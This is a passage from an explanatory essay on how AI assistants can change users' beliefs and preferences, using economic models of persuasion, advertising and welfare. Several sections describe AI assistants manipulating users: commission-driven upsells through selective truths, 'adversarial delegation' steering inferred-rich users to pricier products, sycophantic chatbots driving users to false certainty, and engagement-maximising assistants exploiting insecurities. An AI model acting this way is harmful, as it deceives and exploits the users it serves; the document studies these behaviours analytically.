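# How AI assistants can change what users want as well as what they know

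## What an assistant's answer can change

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person in ordinary language. People ask assistants which phone plan to buy, what a rash might mean, how to word a resignation letter and whether to resign at all. The answer may change what the person believes, and it may also change what the person wants. Economists and philosophers studied both effects long before AI assistants existed, mostly in advertising, politics and medical consent. They still disagree about whether messages change wants, and about whether people lose anything when their wants change.

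*Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, observes that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. In such a model, an assistant's bad answer can hurt the person who asked only by leaving them with false beliefs.

### One purchase, two explanations

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to move from the basic plan of an online service to the premium plan. Premium costs 10 more. The user values its extra features at 20 if they prove useful and at nothing if they don't, and the true chance that they prove useful is 0.4. The features are therefore worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, which is less than 10, so basic is the better choice.

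Suppose two such users, Ana and Ben, start out alike but get different answers. Ana comes away believing the chance is 0.6. She still values the features at 20, so she expects 12 from them and buys. Ben still believes, correctly, that the chance is 0.4, but the conversation has made him care more about what the features do. He now values them at 30 if they prove useful, so he also expects 12 (0.4 × 30) and buys.

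A query is one exchange with the assistant, including any question the assistant asks back. The user's choice is c(*p*, *w*), where *p* is the user's estimate of the chance and *w* is the weight the user puts on the features. The user picks premium whenever *p* × *w* is more than 10. The last two columns of the table below give the average gain or loss from the choice, compared with staying on basic, when the true chance is 0.4.

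| | *p* | *w* | *p* × *w* | Choice | Result by the old weight | Result by the new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the query | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | Basic | 0 | no new weight |
| Ana | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Premium | −2 | no new weight |
| Ben | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | Premium | −2 | +2 |

The quantity *p* is a belief: how likely a person thinks it is that the world is a certain way. The weight *w* expresses a preference: how a person ranks or weighs outcomes, given what they believe. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw a similar line between mental states about what the world is like and mental states about what it ought to be like. Everyday speech blurs this distinction, since Ana and Ben would both now say that they "prefer" premium. But Ana favours premium only because she believes a figure, and would stop favouring it if she no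 longer believed that figure.

An answer can change a choice through the information channel, by changing *p*, or through the preference channel, by changing *w* while *p* stays the same.

Ana loses 2 on average. She ends up 10 ahead if the features prove useful and 10 behind if they don't. She will regret the purchase once she learns the true chance, because she would never have bought at those odds. Ben has no such fact to learn. He has lost 2 by the preferences he had before the query but gained 2 by the ones he has now, so a rule that stopped him from buying would leave him 2 worse off by his current preferences.

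The distortion is the gap between the choice a user makes after a query and the choice that is best by the welfare standard, which is the set of preferences used to judge the user's gains and losses. The standard makes no difference for Ana, because her preferences are the same before and after, but the distortion for Ben depends on which preferences are used. One possible standard is the set of preferences Ben would endorse after calm reflection, with full information and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out, however, that those conditions are themselves preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, and that people differ in them. For example, some people feel that the heat of the moment reveals what they truly want.

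### Telling the channels apart

The two receipts alone don't show which user is Ana and which is Ben. Telling both users the true chance separates them, because Ana goes back to basic and Ben stays where he is. But this test can miss a change in what a user wants. Suppose another user leaves the conversation believing the chance is 0.5 and valuing the features at 24. This user also expects 12 and buys. Told the true chance, the user expects 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 and cancels. The user seems to have been only misinformed, but the value they place on the features has also risen from 20 to 24. It stays there after the correction and could affect their next decision.

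Real messages are even harder to classify. In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) divide models of persuasion into belief-based and preference-based ones, but acknowledge that the boundary is blurry. They mention a shampoo sold under the slogan "We put silk in a bottle", although its maker acknowledged that silk does nothing for the shampoo's performance. A buyer may have falsely believed that silk helps, or may have just liked the idea of silk. Their preference-based class is also broader than Ben's case. It covers every model where a message changes behaviour without changing beliefs, even those where an advertisement makes the product more enjoyable without changing anyone's tastes.

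They keep the division anyway because it matters so much for welfare. If receivers are rational and messages change only their beliefs, persuasion cannot leave receivers worse off on average, since they discount claims from interested sources. Ana's loss therefore depends on the further assumption that she took the figure of 0.6 at face value. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report evidence that people do this. In a study of stock analysts whose firms also did banking business with the companies the analysts rated, large institutional investors ignored the analysts' "buy" recommendations, while small investors followed them.

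Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before the preference that seems to explain it. Ana might keep the premium plan for a year, grow used to the features and come to value them at 30. By then she would have no regrets, so a survey would count her as a satisfied customer even though the process began with a false belief.

### Whom the assistant works for

So far we have considered only the user's gains and losses, which assumes that the assistant is there to serve the user. Economists call whoever hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The classic difficulty is that the agent has aims of its own and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply these terms to AI systems. The system is the agent, and the principal is either its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it)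 or society at large. A system can do exactly what its operator wants and still fail society. Their example is a recommendation model that keeps people on a social network but also makes them more polarised.

An assistant's principal could be the user who asks or the company that provides the assistant. It may also be an advertiser who pays the company, in which case the company is the advertiser's agent and the assistant is its means of doing the job. Suppose the seller of the premium plan pays the assistant's provider a commission on each upgrade. The answer Ana got, which was a failure with the user as principal, was a success with the seller as principal.

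Describing an assistant as an agent with aims need not imply that software has wishes. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) treats the user as the principal and defines what it calls adversarial delegation purely by the assistant's inputs and outputs, without assuming that the assistant intends anything. Adversarial delegation occurs when the assistant, on average, recommends more expensive products to users it has inferred to be rich than to users it has inferred to be poor, although nobody asked it to. In the most extreme case, it does this even though the user asked it not to.

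Some models give the assistant preferences but no reason to persuade the user. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), the assistant has preferences about the conversation itself but no stake in what the user does afterwards. An assistant that earns its provider a commission does have such a stake, so a model that covers Ana and Ben has to include it.

### People outside the conversation

Many answers also affect people outside the conversation. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes an externality as an effect, large enough to be a problem, that economic decisions have on people not directly involved in the transaction. Economists also recognise helpful externalities. Korinek and Balwit add that the people affected have not agreed to the effect and that whoever benefits does not compensate them. They say a system that manipulates consumers into buying goods on false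 pretexts imposes an externality on those consumers, which makes sense if the transaction is treated as the operator's and the consumers as outside it. For an assistant, it is more natural to treat everyone in the conversation as directly involved. Ana's loss of 2 is then simply a failure of an agent to serve its principal.

An informational externality is a gain or loss to people outside the conversation that arises only because the assistant's answer changed what someone knows. Suppose a user describes a cough, and the assistant correctly replies that it sounds like whooping cough, which spreads easily. The user stays at home, and several colleagues avoid infection. If the assistant had instead made the user care more about colleagues' health, without changing the user's beliefs, the colleagues might have gained just as much, but this would not be an informational externality because the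 gain would have come through the user's preferences.

Economists often use "information externality" for something more specific. In *Endogenous Public Information and Welfare in Market Games*, Vives describes people who rely too much on public information because they ignore that acting on their private information makes public statistics more informative for everyone else. He distinguishes this from payoff externalities, where one person's action directly changes another's returns.

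AI assistants may deplete the shared knowledge they rely on. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a model in which a person who works out an answer also adds to a shared stock of knowledge, while an AI system that supplies the answer adds nothing. People then make less effort, the stock shrinks, and the system's answers get worse because they draw on it. This decline ends in collapse only if people sharply cut their effort once the AI has met their immediate need, so the size of the risk depends on how users respond.

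### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any communication that changes a person's beliefs, preferences or actions in a direction that the speaker intends or benefits from. DellaVigna and Gentzkow define it about as broadly, as any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing what the receiver does, excluding bribes and force. Including unintended changes that benefit the speaker matters for assistants. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) doubt that assistants can literally intend to deceive, but note that a badly chosen training objective, or a design meant to keep people engaged, can produce manipulation that nobody planned.

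Manipulation is a narrower idea, and the word usually implies criticism. Philosophers have tried for decades to define it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds problems with each attempt.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats covertness as one way to separate manipulation from persuasion, since people cannot consent to, or resist, an influence they don't notice. But covertness doesn't explain why most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, since both are hard to miss.

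Another proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers little more than hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. Suppose the assistant lied to Ana about the 0.6. The lie did not bypass her reason. It depended on her reasoning correctly, since she had to multiply 0.6 by 20, compare the result with 10 and act on it. If the definition is loosened to include any non-rational influence, it covers far too much, including graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a clean shirt to a job interview.

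Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that to manipulate someone is to deceive them or play on a supposed weakness. This definition covers both lies and guilt trips. It also fits Gabriel and colleagues' example of a fitness assistant, built to maximise engagement, that plays on a user's worries about their body until the user gets injured. But it doesn't explain why deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses should count as the same thing.

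In Robert Noggle's early account, all manipulators try to make a belief, desire or emotion fall short of the norms that govern it. A false belief falls short in this way, and so does guilt out of all proportion to the offence. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says this kind of view, which treats manipulation as trickery, is the most influential, but argues that it fails. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will define manipulation.

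These definitions classify Ben's case differently. The weight of 30 he puts on the software features might have come from a frank description of them, from the order in which the assistant listed the plans, or from an open, relentless appeal to his fear of falling behind his colleagues. The frank description is persuasion on every account. The ordering is a hidden influence, though it may not exploit any weakness peculiar to him. The appeal to fear does exploit a weakness, but openly. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether 30 is a *faulty* weight to put on some software features, and it is hard to say what norm it could break. Whether the assistant changed Ben's beliefs or his wants doesn't settle the matter either, since an assistant can manipulate beliefs as easily as wants.

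Asking whether Ben was harmed doesn't help much either. Carroll and colleagues show that any measure of harm needs a baseline. If the baseline is the person before the change, every change counts as harm, even when someone becomes better informed by reading the news. Researchers have instead tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system. For Ben, that means knowing what he would have come to want if he had never asked.

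### Three views of Ben's purchase

One view combines the claim that tastes stay fixed, which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended in 1977, with the separate claim that persuasion works through information. If both claims are true, a full description of Ben would include something he had learned. A rival view is that persuasion does change what people want. Ben's loss, measured by his old preferences, is then a separate kind of harm that correcting the facts cannot repair. A third view is that people construct their preferences as they choose, so Ben never had a settled 20 for the assistant to distort.

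## The view that tastes stay fixed and persuasion works through information

Many economists would expect that the weight Ben put on the premium features rose from 20 to 30 because he had learned something, or wrongly thought he had. They would then not need a separate preference channel to explain the change.

The best-known argument for this view is in Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, hardly change over time and hardly differ between people. The Latin title means "there is no arguing about tastes". People usually take this to mean that an argument has to stop once two people turn out to like different things, but Stigler and Becker meant that tastes are too alike to argue about. In their opinion, an economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in taste has given up too early. Assuming that tastes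 are fixed forces the economist to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood.

### How a taste can seem to change

In the ordinary theory of demand, people get satisfaction directly from the things they buy. Stigler and Becker suppose that people want more basic things, which they call commodities, such as the enjoyment of music or social distinction. A household makes these from its purchases, time, skills and knowledge. Each commodity has a shadow price, the cost to the household of making one more unit. This price can change when the household's skills or knowledge change, even if shop prices stay the same.

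People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this apparent change of taste as a gain in skill. They write the enjoyment of music as M(*t*, *S*), where *t* is time spent listening and *S* is the listener's skill. Past listening adds to *S*, so an hour of music yields more enjoyment than it used to. Because the same enjoyment now takes less time, the listener consumes more of it. How much the listener cares about musical enjoyment, compared with everything else, does not change.

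Each dose of heroin, by contrast, reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to its cost, the user ends up taking more heroin and feeling less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes addiction, rather than resulting from it as most people would say. They also predict that taxes and arrests should reduce addicts' use of harmful goods like heroin only a little, but should have a larger effect on goods like music, where past use makes present use more rewarding.

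### Advertising with fixed tastes

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the main function of advertising is to create desires. Stigler and Becker replied that it is "neither necessary nor useful" to see advertising this way. In their model, a household that buys a quantity *x* of a product gets *g* × *x* of the commodity it really wants, where *g* depends partly on the advertising it has seen. Each unit of the commodity therefore costs the product's price divided by *g*. An advertisement that raises *g* makes the commodity seem cheaper, so people buy more of the product. The knowledge that advertising produces may be "real or fancied", so people in this model can be badly wrong about what they are getting.

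Ben's purchase fits this model if he wants to save time at work. Before the query, he thought the features, if they proved useful, would save him time worth 20. The conversation convinced him that they would save 50% more time, worth 30. He still values an hour of his time as he did before, so we no longer have to say that he lost 2 by his old preferences and gained 2 by his new ones. He gained 2 if the assistant was right about the time saved, but if it was wrong, he lost 2 and will regret the purchase when he finds out, as Ana will.

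But plenty of advertisements contain almost no information, and an assistant's encouraging remarks may not contain much either. Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, dealt with such cases by treating the advertisement as a good in its own right, one that complements the product. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, an article about a later book by Becker, quotes Murphy's comparison with films and popcorn. Going to a film makes people want popcorn, and economists usually say that people like the two together, not that the film has changed their tastes. Becker and Murphy likewise assume that the consumer has one fixed ranking of combinations of products and advertisements. They cite a study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after buying it. This makes sense if people enjoy the car and the advertisement together, but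 it is odd if advertisements only inform, since the buyer has already decided.

Becker and Murphy think advertising can still be harmful. They argue that many advertisements, especially on television and radio, make people feel worse but still raise demand, by stirring up anxiety, envy or guilt. Suppose the assistant warns Ben that he is falling behind his colleagues. The warning makes him feel worse by 5 whichever plan he has, but it also raises the average value of the premium features to him from 8 to 12. Staying on basic now leaves him at −5, and buying premium leaves him at 12 − 10 − 5 = −3. He buys, and he is 3 worse off than if he had never asked. His preferences over combinations of plans and warnings have not changed.

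Becker suggests that television programmes compensate viewers for sitting through the advertisements. An AI assistant's useful answer could likewise compensate a user for a sales pitch. Because Becker and Murphy treat tastes as fixed, they can ask whether there is too much advertising without first choosing between old and new tastes. The economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman had to make that choice because they modelled advertising as a change in tastes. For Becker and Murphy, whether there is too much depends on how the advertisements affect consumers' satisfaction, how competitive the product's market is, how prices and output respond, and whether consumers pay for the advertising.

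Becker and Murphy keep tastes fixed, but in their model a message can persuade without informing, which contradicts the view's other claim, that persuasion works through information. Ben has no false belief about the plan, so correcting his beliefs wouldn't help him.

### How to persuade a rational listener

The claim that persuasion works through information also has a more mathematical defence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a speaker can benefit from persuading a Bayesian listener, who revises beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, if that listener knows what the speaker wants and never hears a false statement.

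In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start out believing the chance is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order, which witnesses to call and what to ask them. The law then requires him to report the full results. He can't bribe the judge or affect what she gains from a verdict.

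If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, this gives the following results.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Verdict |
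|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 | Acquit |

When the result points to guilt, the judge knows that half of such defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Probability theory puts only one limit on the prosecutor: the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. Here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. He gains because raising her belief to 0.5 wins him a conviction, while lowering it to 0 doesn't hurt him, as she would have acquitted anyway.

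The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number she would have got right by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. The persuasion has therefore not made her worse off, but a full investigation would have let her get all 100 right.

An assistant could do the same with the premium plan. Suppose it can tell which users will find the features useful, and 40 out of 100 users like Ana will. An honest assistant recommends premium to those 40, and each gains 10, for an average of 4 across all 100. An assistant that earns a commission could recommend premium to the same 40 and to 39 of the others. A user who gets the recommendation knows that the chance of finding the features useful is 40/79, slightly more than half, so the features are worth slightly more than 10 on average and the user buys. Sales nearly double and the average gain falls from 4 to 0.1, although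 nobody has lied to these users or changed what they want.

The example assumes commitment, meaning that the prosecutor can't hide or alter the result once he has it. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, explains that the reason for assuming this varies from case to case. A school, for instance, may know every pupil's ability, but employers can interpret its grades because its grading policy is public. An assistant's provider also sets a policy before any particular user arrives, but users rarely know what it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, with a rational listener, a speaker who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so their result is an upper limit on what selective information can achieve against such a listener.

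The model Kamenica describes excludes every means of persuasion except information by assumption, so it isn't evidence that people are persuaded only by information. Kamenica lists preferences, technology and information as the drivers of behaviour, and defines persuasion as influence through information. He counts supplying a complementary good as a way to influence preferences over actions. Becker and Murphy treat advertisements as complementary goods, so those advertisements would not be persuasion in his sense, even though they leave tastes fixed.

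### Flattery and gloss

Economists and cognitive scientists have used informational models to explain several of the harms attributed to AI. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) consider a platform that offers a user one product at a time. The user learns a product's quality only by using it. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that a feature such as an attractive appearance or a delayed, hidden cost keeps the user from noticing the low quality for a while. The platform can identify glossy products because it has data on similar users.

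This knowledge can help or hurt users, since the platform can steer them away from glossy products or towards them. If gloss wears off quickly, there is little profit in selling it, and users are better off than with a less knowledgeable platform. If gloss lasts, the platform pushes glossy products and users are worse off. A wider range of products then makes things worse, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

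The user's taste for quality never changes in this model. The working-paper version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), assumes that users fall short of full rationality in one respect. They don't realise that the platform knows about the gloss, so they learn nothing from what it chooses to offer them. Fully rational users would become suspicious, and the platform's extra knowledge would not be enough to manipulate them in this way.

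The same distinction between wary and unwary users matters for political advice. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI adviser that has better information about some fact than the user does. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for it, but they still learn less than they could because the advice also becomes less responsive to the facts. Naive users mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. In this model, users' wants influence their beliefs through the advice they receive, but the advice doesn't change those wants.

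Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion matters most when people's political preferences and prior beliefs diverge, as when someone hopes that a tax cut will pay for itself but suspects that it won't. Worries about echo chambers usually concern people whose hopes and beliefs already agree.

Flattery can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly about the evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a Bayesian user who starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round the user voices an opinion, and a user who is 70% sure of one answer voices it 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. It either replies impartially, by reporting one of them at random, or flatters the user,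 by making whatever claim, true or false, most strengthens the opinion the user just voiced.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when every reply was flattering. Even a chatbot that flattered in 10% of its replies misled users significantly more often than an impartial one.

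Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since a chatbot can flatter by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also helped. Warned users were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were flattering, but they could spot heavier flattery more easily. With both remedies in place, the problem remained at flattery rates of 20% and above. Warned users were more at risk from a truthful flatterer than from one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. The researchers compare the warned user to the judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy and still convicts more often.

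The comparison is apt for warned users, but the largest effects come from users who misunderstand their source. If a user starts at even odds and has a correct model of the chatbot, probability theory limits the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer to about 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery the user considered possible. Unwarned users far exceeded that limit because they mistook a flattering chatbot for an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues point out that small risks still matter at this scale, quoting a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

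Real advice may also contain enough information to outweigh the flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic. It offered more considerations in favour of what users were already inclined to do, and it used flattering language. On average, its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, which the great majority of experts surveyed had not predicted, though more sycophantic advice moved them less. This is what we would expect if people respond mainly to the content of advice, and it fits experiments linking chatbots' persuasiveness to the factual claims they make. However, an average can hide a few people whose initial leanings keep getting stronger, and a change in someone's decision doesn't show whether their beliefs or their wants changed.

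### Whether the view can be refuted

The obvious objection is that a defender can relabel any change of taste as learning. If Ben had no false beliefs, the defender can say he acquired a skill, and if he acquired no skill, the defender can say he enjoys the plan and the conversation together. Stigler and Becker saw this difficulty and admitted that no direct proof of their thesis is possible. They also called it trivial in one sense, because accepting it only means applying economists' standard logic as widely as possible.

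Stigler and Becker replied that their thesis is also demanding. A change of taste can explain any behaviour, so it explains very little. An explanation based on prices must be consistent with the rule that people buy less of something when it costs more, and it can turn out to be wrong. They predict, for instance, that older people will adapt less than younger people to a permanent change in their surroundings, even if both have the same tastes, because older people have fewer years left to benefit from new skills. They also predict that firms may advertise more when the commodity they help people produce has many close substitutes, whereas under the conventional theory firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to advertise.

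The explanations of Ben's purchase can be tested in the same way. If he has a false belief about how much time the features save, he should cancel when someone corrects it. If he has acquired a skill, he should get more out of the features than a similar person who never had the conversation. If the conversation and the plan are complements, he should enjoy such conversations more, or mind them less, once he owns the plan. Any of these predictions could fail, but if all three did, a defender of fixed tastes could still look for a fourth explanation, and no experiment could rule one out.

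Stigler and Becker would judge the assumption of fixed tastes by how useful it is. That seems reasonable for an economist who wants to predict sales. But usefulness is a much weaker reason to conclude that Ben has suffered no separate kind of harm, because an assumption can predict well without being true. The assumption can matter a lot, as in their discussion of heroin, where they say that users who accurately foresee the consequences are better off than they would be if someone stopped them. This follows if the drug leaves users' tastes unchanged, but if it changes them, we first have to decide which tastes to judge by.

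Other theorists have built models that allow both possibilities. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) compares three models. In the first, preferences change only because a person gets new information. The second also allows changes in the person's prior beliefs, and the third adds changes in fundamental desires. Ben, as originally described, fits only the third.

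In *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), Dietrich and List argue that the information-only approach is elegant but can't account for changes that come from experience or from psychological shifts other than learning. In their model, every option has many features, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. Preferences can change when different features start to motivate the person. An assistant that kept mentioning Ben's colleagues might lead him to consider keeping up with them when he chooses a plan, without telling him anything new about them.

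Someone who thinks tastes stay fixed could answer that Ben always cared about keeping up and the conversation only reminded him. The disagreement would then be about whether a reminder counts as information. The Bayesian models can't settle this, because an ideal Bayesian never forgets anything and so never needs reminding.

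## The view that persuasion changes what people want

If the assistant raised the weight Ben puts on the premium features from 20 to 30 without teaching him anything, it created part of the want that the premium plan then satisfied. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that producers in rich countries do this all the time. He imagined a man visited every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if he bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only provoke them further, he might be better off with fewer demons.

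Galbraith thought that production creates wants both through advertising and by making people want what they see their neighbours buying. He called this the dependence effect, because wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. A society that produces more is therefore not necessarily better off, since it also has more wants to satisfy. Galbraith concluded that goods nobody would want without persuasion have zero utility when the persuasion is set aside. He added that wants which advertising can create can't be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. On this reasoning, the 10 that the conversation added to Ben's weight doesn't count, and Ben has lost 2.

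In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961) agreed that people learn most of their wants from society, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He thought only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy poetry. If learned wants were unimportant, literature would be too. Ben may likewise have learned to care about something worth caring about, so we can't tell from the origin of his new weight whether to count it.

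Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with all the others, and because consumers learn far more from each other's example than from any one seller. These claims about markets are less convincing for an assistant that talks to Ben alone, because no rival seller takes part in the conversation and Ben may decide before he sees what anyone else has chosen.

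### Advertising as a shift in demand

To work out how much anyone gains or loses from advertising, economists need to explain why people respond to it. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) sorts their explanations into three views. On the persuasive view, which was dominant in the first half of the twentieth century, advertising changes tastes. It makes buyers loyal to a brand and less sensitive to its price, so prices rise and new firms struggle to enter the market. On the informative view, which took hold in the 1960s, advertising tells people what is for sale and at what price, which makes them more sensitive to price and increases competition. On the complementary view, which is Becker and Murphy's, people have fixed tastes and enjoy the advertisement and the product together.

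The economist Dorothea Braithwaite was an early defender of the persuasive view. In 1928 she showed that a monopolist's advertising, judged by the tastes buyers had before they saw it, can benefit them only if the price falls. The price might fall if advertising increases sales and producing more lowers the cost per unit. Otherwise buyers pay at least as much as before and also buy extra units that, by their original tastes, are worth less to them than the price.

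Dixit and Norman's *Advertising and Welfare* (1978) took this further by counting the seller's profit too, and by also judging the outcome by people's tastes afterwards. It represented advertising as a shift in demand, so that people buy more at any given price after the campaign.

Suppose a single company sells premium access by the hour, and an extra hour costs it nothing to provide. At a price of *P*, a user buys 12 − *P* hours. The company earns the most by charging 6, and the user then buys 6 hours and pays 36. A campaign costing 10 per user makes every hour seem worth 2 more, so the user now buys 14 − *P* hours. The most profitable price rises to 7, and the user buys 7 hours and pays 49. Revenue per user rises by 13, so the company is 3 better off after paying for the campaign.

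Judged by the user's old tastes, the 6 hours the user bought before the campaign were worth between 12 and 6 each, or 54 in total. The user paid 36 for them and so came out 18 ahead. By the same tastes, the 7 hours bought after the campaign are worth 59.5 but cost 49, so the user comes out only 10.5 ahead. The table repeats the calculation with the new tastes.

| Tastes used for both situations | User's gain before | User's gain after | Change for user | Change for company | Total change |
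|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 18 | 10.5 | −7.5 | +3 | −4.5 |
| New | 30 | 24.5 | −5.5 | +3 | −2.5 |

The campaign pays for the company but makes the two parties together worse off, whichever tastes we use. Dixit and Norman showed that this follows from a general difference between what a seller gains and what society gains. When advertising raises the price, the seller earns more on units that people would have bought anyway. That money only moves from buyers to the seller, so it adds to profit but not to total welfare. For a small increase in advertising,

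change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (units bought before × rise in price).

In the example this gives 3 − (6 × 1) = −3, which lies between the two exact answers. Which tastes are used makes little difference when the change is small, because it affects only units the buyer was nearly indifferent about. A small amount of advertising that raises the price can therefore benefit society only if it is profitable, but being profitable isn't enough.

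It also follows that a monopolist advertises too much. At the most profitable level of advertising, cutting back slightly would barely reduce the company's profit, but it would lower the price and leave buyers better off. Dixit and Norman found that the case for calling advertising excessive is stronger in markets with a few large sellers, and stronger still where many sellers offer slightly different products.

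This seems to avoid choosing between old and new preferences only under conditions that Ben's case doesn't meet. The price of his plan stays at 10, and the weight he puts on the features rises by half, which is too much to count as a small change. Whether he gained or lost still depends on which preferences we use. Even for ordinary markets, Bagwell reports mixed evidence on whether advertising raises prices. If a campaign only tells new customers that a product exists, and each unit costs the same to make, the most profitable price doesn't change.

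### What the critics said was missing

Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected in 1979 that people may really get more out of a product after a campaign, for example because it now brings them prestige. In the example, each of the 6 hours the user was already buying now seems worth 2 more, a total of 12 that Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out. If we judge the user's position before the campaign by the old tastes and afterwards by the new ones, it rises from 18 to 24.5. By this measure, the user gains 6.5, and the user and company together gain 9.5.

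Dixit and Norman (1979) published a two-page reply, also titled *Advertising and Welfare*. Their original method already excluded the 12 because it required using the same tastes for both situations, whichever tastes we choose. Subtracting 18 from 24.5 breaks this rule because it puts satisfaction under the old tastes and satisfaction under the new ones on a single scale. Bagwell notes that Dixit and Norman acknowledged leaving out any extra value on units people were already buying.

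Their caution seems justified where demand is the only evidence. A demand curve measures how much someone would pay to have an hour rather than go without it. It moves the same way whether the campaign makes the hour more pleasant or makes going without it more unpleasant, as Becker and Murphy's anxiety-provoking advertisements do. The 12 could therefore be a benefit to the user or a new discomfort that the company charges to relieve. Fisher and McGowan's objection is strong when there is separate evidence that people enjoy the product more.

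Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the same article, accepted the new tastes as the standard but found a different gap in Dixit and Norman's method. It works for a single consumer, but when there are several, an advertisement can also change who buys. Suppose a company sells one licence, to a user who values it at 8, while another user values it at 3. A campaign raises the second user's value to 12, the price goes up, and the second user buys the licence instead. The company has still sold only one licence, so a calculation that treats all buyers as one person shows no benefit to set against the cost of the campaign. By the new tastes, however, the licence now goes to someone who values it at 12 instead of someone who values it at 8, a gain of 4.

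Bagwell explains that if we accept these objections and count all the extra value buyers place on a product after a campaign, a monopolist advertises too little whenever advertising doesn't raise the price. It may do so even when the price rises. Dixit and Norman's conclusion therefore depends on not counting that value.

In the textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare*, Tremblay and Tremblay (2012) judge persuasive advertising by the tastes people had before seeing it, and informative advertising by the tastes they have afterward. Someone who learns from an advertisement that broccoli is healthy was getting the health benefits all along, so the better-informed judgment should count. This approach is sensible, but we can apply it only if we know whether an advertisement changed people's beliefs or their tastes.

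### Predictions that could separate beliefs from preferences

DellaVigna and Gentzkow list several ways belief-based and preference-based persuasion should differ in practice. If messages work by changing beliefs, they should have less effect on people who already know a lot. Daniel Ackerberg tested this with a new brand of yoghurt by comparing households' purchases with the television advertisements they had seen. For households that had never bought the yoghurt, one more advertisement a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut. For households that had bought it before, the effect was a fifth as large and not statistically significant.

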